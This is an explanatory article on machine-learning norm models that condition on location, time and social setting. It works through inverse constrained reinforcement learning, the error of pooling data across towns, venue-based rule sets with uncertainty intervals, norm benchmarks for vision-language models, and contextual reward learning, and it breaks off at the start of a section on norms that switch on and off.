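# Conditioning learned norm models on location, time and social setting

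## Norm models that take context as an input

A norm model is a machine-learning model that rates how permitted, forbidden or expected an action is in a given situation. Engineers train these models on records of human behavior or on human judgments, and robots and self-driving cars can use them to choose actions that the people around them will accept. What people accept varies from place to place. Talking at full volume is fine in a cafeteria but rude in a library. Turning right on red after stopping is legal in most of California but illegal in New York City. A model can account for these differences if it receives the place, time of day, venue or social setting as an input, along with what the machine perceives of the scene. Ideas about what a norm is come mostly from psychology and sociology, and much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning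 in which an agent learns to act to collect reward.

### Norms, costs and demonstrations

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, some action in some context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand it of each other. Lining up to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it of each other. Norms also come in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", which Malle and colleagues represent with a number between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 for optional actions.

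The context in that definition matters a great deal. When the same researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. This was early research, and people who look at one scene at a time may well name the norms specific to it. Still, a robot with a single list of rules for all occasions would miss most of the norms those people named.

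Engineers often write a norm as a cost function, c(s,a), which assigns a penalty to each action a in each state s. In driving, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Cutting in two meters ahead of a truck at highway speed gets a high cost, and merging into a wide gap gets a cost near zero. The agent tries to keep the cost low or below a limit, and a cost with a limit is called a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which hold the cost to its minimum on every occasion, from soft constraints, which allow occasional high costs as long as the expected total stays under the limit. "Never drive into an occupied crosswalk" is a natural hard constraint, while a delivery robot might have "Don't block the sidewalk for long" as a soft one.

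Liu and colleagues use an example with two routes to show that it can matter a good deal whether a machine learns a constraint or only a penalty. In a version with illustrative numbers, the short route passes through a certain spot and is worth 10 points, while the longer route avoids the spot and is worth 9. Experts always take the longer route. Two explanations fit this behavior perfectly. The spot may be off limits, or it may carry a penalty of 1.2, which lowers the short route's value to 8.8. In a new environment where the longer route is worth only 8.6, an agent that learned the constraint still avoids the spot, while one that learned the penalty drives through it.

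The machine receives human behavior as demonstrations, which are records of what a person did in a situation, such as ten seconds of logged speed and steering from a driver joining a highway. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from these records the reward or cost that would explain them. If a driver takes a detour around a certain street every morning, the algorithm infers that the street carries a cost. The variant that Liu and colleagues survey works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm plans the best route under its current constraints, compares the plan with what the experts did, and adds a constraint where the plan goes and the experts don't. It stops when the plan matches the demonstrations.

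The inference never has a unique answer. A driver who takes a detour, for example, may be avoiding children or speed bumps. Researchers therefore add a preference, not derived from the data, for simple explanations, such as the smallest set of forbidden states that accounts for the behavior.

### What conditioning changes

A pooled model fits one function, c(s,a), to the data from all contexts together. A conditioned model fits c(s,a|x), where the context x consists of features of the situation that can alter which behavior is expected but that the agent's current action does not change. Each measured feature in x, such as the town or the hour, is a context variable. The distance to the car ahead belongs to the state rather than the context, because braking changes it.

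The line is not perfectly sharp, since a car that keeps driving will eventually reach another town. Formal treatments draw it more strictly. In the standard formalism, the contextual Markov decision process, the context stays fixed for a whole episode (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, 2015). *When to ASK* (2026) keeps the same convention. A trip across a city boundary then counts as two episodes, unless the engineer relaxes the convention and lets x change along the route.

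For a neural network that outputs a cost, treating the town as context or as part of the state makes little difference to the architecture, but it affects planning and how well the model generalizes. Hallak and colleagues point out that if the context never changes within an episode, no action leads from a state in one context to a state in another. The enlarged state space therefore splits into unconnected pieces, and a learner that treats it as a single space generalizes worse. They note that with a handful of known contexts, one can fit a separate model for each. This works for two towns with enough data, but not for ten thousand intersections.

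An engineer can condition a policy instead of a cost. A conditioned policy maps s and x directly to an action, such as the car's next few positions. A conditioned cost outputs a penalty, and a separate planner looks for an action that keeps the penalty low. The policy is simpler to train because the engineer can fit it directly to what people did. But Liu and colleagues warn that small errors in a copied policy can cascade, and that such a policy is hard to move to an environment with different dynamics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise argues for learning rewards, because even a change in the environment's noise can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

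There is some experimental support for learning norms separately from policies. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred them to two other simulated agents, a point-shaped robot and a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance, but agents that used constraints from two baseline methods did not. The experiment changed the agent's body and kept the constraint the same, as when different vehicles must obey the same speed limit. Moving a car to another town instead changes the norm and keeps the body the same. Separating the norm from the policy still applies in that case, since a van and a sports car can share one cost function for a town even though they need different policies to keep the cost low.

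### Why pooling fails

Suppose drivers in one town yield to a waiting pedestrian 9 times in 10, and drivers in another town yield 2 times in 10. An engineer collects 1,000 demonstrations in each town and fits a pooled model with no input that identifies the town. Its best-fitting estimate is the overall frequency, (900 + 200) / 2,000, or 55%. This is 35 percentage points too low for the first town and 35 too high for the second.

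Collecting more of the same data won't help, because even with a million demonstrations from each town, the model would still estimate 55%, only with greater confidence. If one town supplies more data than the other, the estimate is less accurate for the town that supplied less. With 1,800 demonstrations from the first town and 200 from the second, the pooled estimate is 83%, which is off by 7 points in the first town and by 63 in the second. A model conditioned on the town, x, would learn about 90% for the first and 20% for the second from the same records.

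Pooling the two towns' data distorts the inferred penalties as well as the frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For a single choice between yielding and driving on, the logarithm of the odds of yielding then equals the net penalty for driving on, which is the penalty minus the value of the time saved. This net penalty is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, in the first town and ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.4, in the second. The pooled figure is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. A car that planned with the pooled figure would treat driving past a waiting pedestrian as having almost no net penalty in a town where nine drivers in ten stop.

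Pooling is the better choice where the contexts agree, because every record then bears on the same quantity. It can also work where something in the scene, such as the style of the road signs, shows which town it is. But two contexts can produce identical observations, as *When to ASK* notes, and then the model can't distinguish them. Most methods for inferring constraints don't account for the problem. They typically assume that all demonstrations come from one expert, or from several with identical objectives, according to Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*.

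Right turns on red are a real example of the same problem. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) motivates its driving model, AnyD, with the example of a car that learned to handle intersections in San Francisco and would make illegal turns in New York City. California lets drivers turn right on red after stopping unless a sign forbids it (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 21453*). New York State gives the same permission "except in a city having a population of one million or more" (New York State Senate, *Traffic-control signal indications*). New York City has prohibited turns on red since 1937, except where a sign allows them, according to a 2023 resolution of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors.

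Without a location input, a method that infers hard constraints does worse than averaging, because the constraint it learns from pooled data is as lenient as the most lenient place in the data. In the basic method that Liu and colleagues describe, the algorithm cannot forbid anything that a demonstrator did. If an engineer pools the data from the two cities, a single San Francisco driver who turns on red at an ordinary intersection is enough to make the turn permissible at every similar intersection in New York.

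The contrast between the two cities has also become less clear than in the textbook version. San Francisco put up "No Turn on Red" signs throughout its Tenderloin neighborhood in 2021, and the city transport agency's web page, SFMTA's *No Turn on Red Downtown Expansion Project*, describes an extension to about 200 downtown intersections. The agency's progress map, SFMTA's *No Turn On Red Expansion* (2026), showed 161 of them as complete on July 29, 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Advocacy group calls on city to make every intersection* (2026) reported that in November the city was close to approving more than 150 others. A model that takes only the city as context pools intersections that have signs with those that don't, which repeats the two-town mistake within San Francisco. Demonstrations from before a sign went up will also mislead it.

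### Law, custom and what people do

Written law, custom and behavior can each differ from place to place, and they don't always change together. Written law is what a legislature or agency has enacted, like New York's rule on red lights. Custom is what people in a place demand of each other. Zhu and colleagues mention the Pittsburgh left, in which a driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. This is a local courtesy, not part of the traffic code, and a visitor who accelerates on green will have to brake for the turning car. Behavior is what people actually do, whether because of law, custom, or something else, such as being late for work.

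Demonstrations show only behavior, and Malle and colleagues give two reasons why norms can't be inferred from behavior alone. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see, and things people want to do look much like things others expect of them. At an ice-cream stand in summer, an observer sees a crowd queueing and a crowd eating, but only the queueing follows a norm. To tell the two apart, an observer needs other evidence, such as the time people give up by waiting or the scolding a line-cutter gets. The law, however, is available in writing. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model adapt a driving plan to passages from the local driver handbook instead of inferring the rules from demonstrations.

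The distinction can be tested on a street where most drivers speed. On British roads with a 20 mph limit, 76% of cars exceeded the limit in 2024 and 10% exceeded it by more than 10 mph, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024*. Those figures come from free-flowing traffic, which the Department for Transport says is not typical of most 20 mph roads, so the share on an ordinary 20 mph street could be lower. Compliance also depends heavily on road type. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* put the share of speeding car drivers at 43% on 30 mph roads and 9% on single carriageways under the national speed limit.

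A conditioned model that learns from a street like this will learn its drivers' speeds accurately, so it will assign a low penalty to 25 mph and quite possibly a higher one to 20, since few people drive that slowly. Conditioning removes the error of averaging over places, but it also makes the model reproduce local lawbreaking more closely. Engineers can't easily fix this by keeping only the careful drivers, because many otherwise careful drivers speed. Speeding is the risky behavior that American drivers report most often, and for a substantial share of them it is the only one, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding*.

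The custom on such a street is harder to establish. In the foundation's survey of US drivers, most agreed that posted limits are appropriate, but many also found 10 mph over the limit acceptable, and nearly half thought it safer to keep up with traffic than to obey the limit, as summarized in Insurance Journal's *Despite Risk, Speeding Becoming Normalized AAA Study Finds* (2026). The survey covered only drivers, and only in the US. People who live on a 20 mph street and cross it on foot are also part of the community, and they may expect drivers to behave differently.

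A designer cannot determine from demonstrations alone, however many there are, whether a car should follow the legal limit or the speed people actually drive. The answer depends partly on what the model is for. To predict what other cars will do, the model needs data on how people drive, including when they speed. To choose the car's own speed, it needs the legal limit, which has to come from a map, a sign or a handbook, and it may also need to allow for custom where the law permits.

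A designer who has settled that point must still decide which variables should count as context. The town was enough for the yielding example but too coarse for turns on red. Finer contexts have less data. A single intersection at a single hour may have few demonstrations or none, so the model must get its estimate from somewhere else. Some inputs may also be proxies that carry information about a protected trait, such as race, and let it affect the output. Neighborhoods differ in race and income as well as in driving habits, so a car that learns to yield less on certain streets will yield less to the people who live there.

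## Rules tied to a recognized venue or social setting

The simplest way to make a norm model depend on context is to recognize the setting and activate its rules. A classifier takes a camera image and returns a label such as "library", and the robot looks up what it may, must and must not do in a library. In the notation c(s,a|x), the context x is then one setting from a short list. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) represents the stored rules as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and the strength of the demand along the third. Choosing a context selects one slice. Most actions have no entry in that slice, so the robot can ignore them.

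People can read and correct such rules much more easily than the weights of a neural network. Robots can acquire rules for a given setting fairly easily, but it has proved harder for them to determine from camera images which rules apply.

### Norms with an uncertainty interval

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, represent a norm as a context, an action and an operator (obligatory, forbidden or permissible). They attach an interval between 0 and 1 to each norm and call the result a belief-theoretic norm. The intervals below are their examples for a library, and the other columns follow from the intervals.

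| Norm in the library | Interval | Support for | Support against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence. Unlike ordinary probability, it lets an observer leave some confidence uncommitted instead of dividing it all between "true" and "false". The lower end of the interval, called belief, is the share of confidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that supports the opposite, so the width is the uncommitted share. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish a robot that has never seen a library, which assigns [0, 1] to every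 library norm, from one that has watched hundreds of people split evenly on a norm, which assigns it something like [0.49, 0.51].

The robot treats each person, or each sign on the wall, as a source of evidence. If a patron reads at a table, that counts as a vote that reading is permissible. The robot then takes a weighted average of its old interval and the interval that the new observation implies:

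new lower end = p₁ × old lower end + p₂ × observation's lower end

The upper end follows the same formula, and the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. An observation that settles the question gives the interval [1, 1] for a yes and [0, 0] for a no. The averaging is a later refinement of Dempster's original rule for combining evidence, which works poorly when sources contradict each other.

A robot can learn whether "talking is permissible in the library" by updating an interval that starts at [0, 1], with illustrative weights of 0.8 on the old interval and 0.2 on each new observation. It first sees a patron chatting at the checkout counter and counts this as [1, 1]. The lower end rises to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the upper end stays at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The robot then reads a "No talking" sign, which implies [0, 0]. The lower end falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the upper end to 0.8 × 1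 = 0.8. The interval is now [0.16, 0.8], which leaves most of the robot's confidence uncommitted.

A second robot that reads the sign before it sees the patron ends at [0.2, 0.84], because the rule gives more weight to recent evidence. Two observers differ more when they see different parts of the library. One that stays near the checkout counter will conclude that people may talk, and one that stays in the reading room will conclude the opposite. They may also trust sources differently, for instance by giving a librarian more weight than a child who runs past the shelves. Since both store norms in the same form, they can at least compare intervals to find where they disagree.

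In the example, the interval's width shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with every observation, regardless of its content, so it measures how much the robot has seen, not how much people agree. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, supports this. All participants accepted reading in the library, and 42% accepted talking. A simulated robot ended with intervals of [0.63, 1.0] for reading and [0.27, 0.64] for talking, both 0.37 wide. The disagreement over talking is reflected in the interval's position. A narrow interval near the middle means that the robot has plenty of evidence that people disagree.

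### How much the rules differ between scenes

The human judgments behind this work come from two online experiments. In one, the survey of everyday scenes described earlier, nearly every prescription people named belonged to a single scene. Permitted actions were almost as specific to one scene. Sarathy and colleagues took the seven most common ones for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, and found that only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

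In the other experiment, 360 participants judged a fixed list of 14 actions for each picture. Seven were common answers for that scene, and seven came from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions as permitted, but they also accepted 66.1% of the actions from other scenes. So the scenes differ a good deal less than people's spontaneous lists suggest. Washing your hands is acceptable in a library, for example, even though few people would think to list it. Some scenes were also stricter than others, as participants accepted 43% of the actions from other scenes in the library and 75% on a jogging path.

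Prohibitions carry over between scenes more than prescriptions do. When Malle and colleagues compared the ten most common norms of each type across eight scenes, 87.5% of the prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. A designer could therefore reuse many prohibitions across settings and work mostly on the prescriptions for each one.

To test their learning rule, Sarathy and colleagues gave it the answers of 30 participants, one person at a time, for the library and the jogging path. The intervals narrowed around the actual share of people who accepted each action. This tests the arithmetic more than how well a robot would learn, because the algorithm received the name of the scene and each person's verdict, which a real robot has to work out for itself.

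### A robot that asks

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, applied the same kind of norm to a physical robot, the humanoid Pepper. They drove it through ten rooms on the Penn State campus, two from each of five categories: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen.

In each room, Pepper turned its head from side to side for 20 seconds and recorded video. A neural network trained on photographs of places converted the frames into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize an image. Pepper's software used the distance between these vectors and the nearest cluster stored from earlier rooms to decide whether the room was of a new kind. If the kind was familiar, a small classifier named it. Pepper announced its guess, and the experimenter typed in the correct label.

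The software then grouped the new vectors into clusters, kept the center and spread of each cluster, and deleted the images. Networks that learn new categories one after another tend to forget old ones. To prevent this, the software generated artificial vectors from the stored centers and spreads and retrained the classifier on these and the new data. Learning a room took about a minute. Finally, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. The questions covered actions chosen at random from a set of six, which included talking loudly, talking quietly and walking.

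Pepper was right about four of the five rooms in a new category and four of the five in a known one. The reported accuracy is 80% in both cases, but with so few rooms, one more mistake in either group would have lowered that group's accuracy to 60%.

Pepper asked three questions in each of ten rooms, and the table of learned norms accounts for all 30. In six cases it asked about the same action in both rooms of a category, and in all six it got two different answers. For example, the experimenter said no to quiet talking in one library and yes in the other, which Pepper stored as [0, 0.5]. The experimenter based the answers on earlier norm studies, so the contradictions may reflect disagreement among the people in those studies more than differences between the rooms. Either way, two visits were not enough to settle any of these six norms. Where Pepper had asked only once, it stored the answer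 with complete certainty, as [1, 1] or [0, 0]. Sarathy and colleagues start from [0, 1] to avoid such certainty after a single answer.

The experimenter corrected the label before the questions began, so Pepper's recognition errors did not affect its stored norms. Ayub and Wagner's experiment shows that a robot can collect rules room by room with little burden on the people around it. They left acting on the norms to future work, so the experiment does not show whether those people would have found the robot's behavior acceptable.

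### Details that reverse a rule

A room label leaves out who is in the room and what they are doing there. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for the barista on duty. Dancing in a hospital waiting room is acceptable for a small child but not for an adult visiting a dying relative. Both examples come from *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 norms in 129 settings. Each norm labels a behavior as expected, okay or unexpected under certain constraints, such as a person's role or age, the time of day, the country, or something else the person is doing. The collection has about 63,000 different constraints, and the average norm has 2.6. Ziems and colleagues gave crowd workers a setting and a behavior and asked them when each of the three labels would apply, so the collection includes, by design, cases where the same behavior gets different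 labels under different constraints.

Such rules can't simply be combined. A waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while they work, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while serving customers. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was sound without it. A robot that looks up rules by label therefore may not be able to derive the rule for a combination of labels from the rules for each one.

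The best classifier that Ziems and colleagues trained on NormBank, which used a small language model by today's standards, chose the right label for 75.4% of the pairs of setting and behavior it had not seen in training. The labels are less reliable than that figure suggests. When other people checked a sample of the human-written entries, they judged only 55% of the situations correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what annotators knew. One marked honoring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. All the annotators lived in the United States, so even a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would only have learned what some American crowd workers expect of Cambodians.

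Malle and colleagues face the same difficulty in planning a robot nurse's assistant. The rule "Be quiet in a patient's room" needs exceptions for answering a patient's question and for announcing oneself when bringing medication. They propose to store variants of each context, such as a patient's room with the patient alone, with a doctor present, or with a visitor. The variants share most of their rules, but their number grows quickly. Ten rooms, four activities and five roles make 200 combinations, most of which will have little data.

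### Vision-language models as norm models

Large models that take both images and text don't need a fixed list of labels, but they have to infer from the scene what people expect in it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question offers five possible next actions, most of them plausible, and the model must choose the most appropriate one and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to keep one's own footing. Humans got both parts right 92.4% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time. In a sample of 100 tasks, over 70% of model errors came from faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% from misperceiving the scene.

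Those models are now old, and later work has also questioned the answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review EgoNormia's answers and found frequent disagreement, mostly about what mattered in the scene and what should come first. In one clip of a person mowing a lawn, the official answer concerned cleaning up afterward and left out the immediate safety of mowing. When two people independently annotated the same clips for NoRA, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions would be reasonable but 0.61 on which one to choose, so a test with a single right answer counts some reasonable choices as errors.

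Models also score much better when the question is simpler. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) asked models directly about five norms, and GPT-4o was right 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images. A robot on an errand has to notice that a norm applies without being asked about it.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests planners in 550 simulated scenes where they can reach an ordinary goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. For instance, a planner may be told to go to a trash bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view and no mention of traffic rules. Together, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. Newer models have since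 replaced all three, but the gap remains. In *NormGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks, but only a little over half of them in a way that respected the norm.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same scenes.

| Added to the task and image | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
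| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small model trained to spot norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The retrieval condition resembles the method described at the start of this section. The software searched NormBank using the location, visible objects and task, and gave the planner the best matches, but this barely helped. Describing only the relevant facts of the scene worked almost as well as stating the rule. The planner evidently already contained most of the norms but failed to connect them to the scene.

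This comparison calls for caution. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so a better search might have helped more. In EgoNormia, retrieving similar worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Some of the scene descriptions also come close to stating the norm. The description of a friend's bedroom, for example, includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open. Knowing the rule is also not always enough, since an explicit instruction to use the crosswalk raised compliance on the road-crossing task only from 37.3% to 38.7%.

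### Mixed, mistaken and uncertain labels

A hospital cafeteria has two correct labels. An image classifier will probably label it "cafeteria", and a map of the building will label it "hospital". People may talk at normal volume there, as in any cafeteria, but a nurse's assistant must still not discuss a patient's diagnosis over lunch. A robot therefore needs both sets of rules. Because applying both produces conflicts, such as "be quiet" against "talk normally", the robot also needs priorities among its norms, which it can also learn from people.

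When a library holds a party in the evening, a classifier trained on rooms will still return "library" because the walls and shelves look the same, but the library's usual rules will be wrong for the party. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, offer a useful way to separate rules from places. They define an "institution" as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as a store in which buyers pay sellers for goods. A separate mapping links the roles and objects to particular people, robots and things. One institution can apply to many places, and several can apply to the same place. The party would then be a separate institution, with the librarian as host and the checkout desk as the bar. However, someone has to specify the institution beforehand, and the robot still has to detect that the party has started.

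A setting can also be a mixture, as when a few party guests linger in a library while others have gone back to their books. Fuzzy logic suits such cases because it lets a statement be partly true. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) uses it in a control system for social robots. In its example, a distance of two meters counts as "medium" to degree 0.7 and as "low" to degree 0.5. Fuzzy rules give sensor readings a social meaning in this way, and a separate check decides whether an action suits the situation before the robot carries it out. People who talked with Nao, a small humanoid robot, running SONAR enjoyed the conversation more and trusted the robot more than people did with a version that lacked norm awareness. That version also never took the initiative, which may explain part of the difference. A degree of truth is different from a probability, since a robot can be certain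 that a room is half library and half party. Probability describes uncertainty, such as when a robot with a dirty lens is unsure whether it is in an ordinary library.

Sarathy and colleagues simulated how uncertainty about location affects learning. Two robots moved from a library into a boardroom and observed what people did. One always had its correct location. The other's location was uncertain near the doorway, and it counted what it observed there toward both rooms. Everyone accepted talking in the boardroom, but only 42% accepted it in the library. For talking in the library, the first robot ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] and the second with [0.57, 0.78]. The second interval is narrower because it rests on more observations, but it excludes the true figure. Walking was accepted by 91% in the library and 32% in the boardroom, but the second robot's intervals were [0.45, 0.67]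 and [0.33, 0.55], much closer together than the true figures. This is the pooling error again, caused here by a bad label instead of a missing input. Leaving out the doorway observations would have given the second robot wider but more accurate intervals.

The harm from acting on a wrong scene label depends on which place the robot mistakes for which. The acceptance rates for imported actions give a rough estimate. If a robot mistakes a library for another scene and does something people commonly permit in that other scene, about 57% of judgments would reject the action, compared with 25% for the same kind of mistake on the jogging path. Mistakes about strict places are worse, so a robot shouldn't simply act on the most likely label.

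Suppose a robot's classifier gives an 80% chance that the robot is in a kitchen and a 20% chance that it is in a library. Speaking loudly carries no penalty in a kitchen and a penalty of 10 in a library, while speaking softly carries a penalty of 1 in either, since people may not hear. If the robot relied only on the most likely label, it would speak loudly. But the expected penalty for speaking loudly is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for speaking softly, so the robot should speak softly. It should speak loudly only if the chance of a library is below 10%. This calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, meaning that 80% of the rooms it calls kitchens with 80% confidence are kitchens.

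A robot can also ask someone to confirm its label for the room. This took Pepper about five seconds, which is a short delay for a robot that will spend an hour in the room but annoying for one that passes through twenty rooms on a delivery. A correction such as "No, we aren't in the patient room" also helps later, because the robot can link the right label to what its camera shows. Limits that prevent the most serious harms, such as running into people, should apply in every room, including those the robot fails to recognize.

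## Cost functions whose weights depend on context

Engineers can train a single cost function whose weights change with the context. Each weight sets how much one feature of a situation, such as noise or speed, adds to the cost. A robot that stores separate rules for every combination of room, activity and role will have little data for most of them, whereas a single function can use demonstrations from one context to help with others. For example, if noise matters more at night on one street, it probably does on the next street too. The robot can also use the function to compute costs in a context that nobody has demonstrated.

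### One function for many contexts

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that describe where each action leads, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count less. A contextual Markov decision process adds a set of contexts and a mapping from each context x to an ordinary process. These processes share their states, actions and discount factor, but their rewards r(s,a|x) and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,x) can differ. For example, snow changes the transitions because a braking car takes longer to stop, while a school zone changes the rewards. Most of the literature uses rewards, and a cost is a negative reward, c = −r.

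The simplest way to make the reward depend on context is a linear form:

r(s,a|x) = xᵀWφ(s,a)

Here φ(s,a) is a list of features of the state and action, x is a list of context variables, and W is a table of numbers with a row for each context variable and a column for each feature. Multiplying x by W gives the feature weights for that context.

Suppose a car comes up behind a person walking along the edge of the road. The context variables are the shares of buildings on the street that are homes and warehouses. The features φ are progress and closeness to the person. If the car keeps its speed, φ = (1, 0.5), and if it slows down and moves over, φ = (0.4, 0.1). With illustrative weights, the rewards are as follows.

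| Street | x | Weight on progress | Weight on closeness | Keep speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All homes | (1, 0) | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| All warehouses | (0, 1) | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 70% homes | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.6 | −3.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The first two rows of weights are W. The car slows down among homes and keeps its speed among warehouses. Even if the training data contained no mixed streets, the model still produces a decision for the street with 70% homes, which is to slow down. The car would keep its speed if fewer than half of the buildings were homes.

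That answer depends on the assumption that the weights change linearly with context. On a mixed street, children and trucks may meet, so closeness could matter more there than on either pure street. The linear form can't represent this unless the engineer adds a context variable for the combination.

The context variables also determine whether contexts share what the model learns. If x is a label, with a 1 for the current town and a 0 for every other, each town gets its own row of W. This amounts to fitting a separate model for each town, and it gives no weights for a new one. Sharing requires either variables that describe what towns have in common or a learned vector for each region, which some driving models use.

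### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learn W from experts who act in many different contexts. They summarize a policy by its feature expectations, μ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects over an episode. For a given W, the value of a policy in context x is then xᵀWμ. Their loss function is the average over contexts of

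xᵀW(μ_model − μ_expert)

where μ_model belongs to the best policy under the current W. The loss is therefore the margin by which the model's plan beats the expert's behavior according to the current weights. It can't be negative, because the plan is the best available under those weights, and it reaches zero when the expert's behavior is equally good. Setting all of W to zero would also give a loss of zero, since every policy would then be worth the same. One version of the algorithm avoids this by rescaling W to length 1 after each step.

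For any fixed policy, the margin is a linear function of W. The loss is the largest margin over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped, so descent won't get stuck in a local minimum. The loss has no gradient at the kinks where the policy with the largest margin changes, so the algorithm uses a subgradient, which is the slope of a line that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. The subgradient's entry for context variable i and feature j is xᵢ times the difference between the model's and the expert's total for feature j.

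Suppose the current weights make the car keep its speed on a street of homes where the expert slowed down. For this single decision, the feature difference is (0.6, 0.4). With a step size of 0.5, the update lowers the homes row by 0.3 for progress and 0.2 for closeness, and does not change the warehouse row. On the street with 70% homes, the same feature difference would change both rows, in proportion 0.7 to 0.3. The algorithm works even with one demonstration per context, because errors from small samples average out over many steps.

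For a new context, a planner can compute the weights and plan from scratch. If there isn't time for that, it can reuse policies from earlier contexts. When the transitions are the same everywhere, the planner evaluates each stored policy with the new weights and, in each state, picks the action with the highest value under any of them. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in value is at most proportional to the distance between the new context and the nearest stored one. The proof assumes that W, the mapping from contexts to weights, is given, so it covers errors in planning but not errors in the learned weights.

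They also compared this approach with treating the context as part of the state. In a small grid world, running time grew with the number of contexts when the context was part of the state, but stayed flat with the contextual method.

The hardest test used hospital records, in four-hour steps, of 14,591 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task was to predict which of five dose ranges of blood-pressure drugs clinicians chose for patients outside the training data. These choices reflect medical judgment more than social norms, but the learning problem is the same. The context consisted of seven traits, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start.

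| Method | Matched the clinicians' choice |
|---|---|
| Reward weights from a neural network | 83.7% |
| Policy copied directly from clinicians | 73.1% |
| Reward weights linear in the context | 45.2% |

The linear form did well in a simulator built to be linear but failed on real records. A neural network that maps x to the weights fits much better, though its loss is not convex in the network's parameters. Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that physicians adapt treatment to the patient. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it didn't test the same reward network without the patient's traits. The best result also came from a far larger network than the one that copied the policy, with layers of up to 20,000 units compared with 625, so size may explain some of the gap.

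### Norms that switch on and off

In the linear form, every feature has a weight in every context, but many norms don't apply most of the time. For example, a privacy norm matters when a household robot is about to enter an occupied bathroom, but has no bearing on the kitchen.

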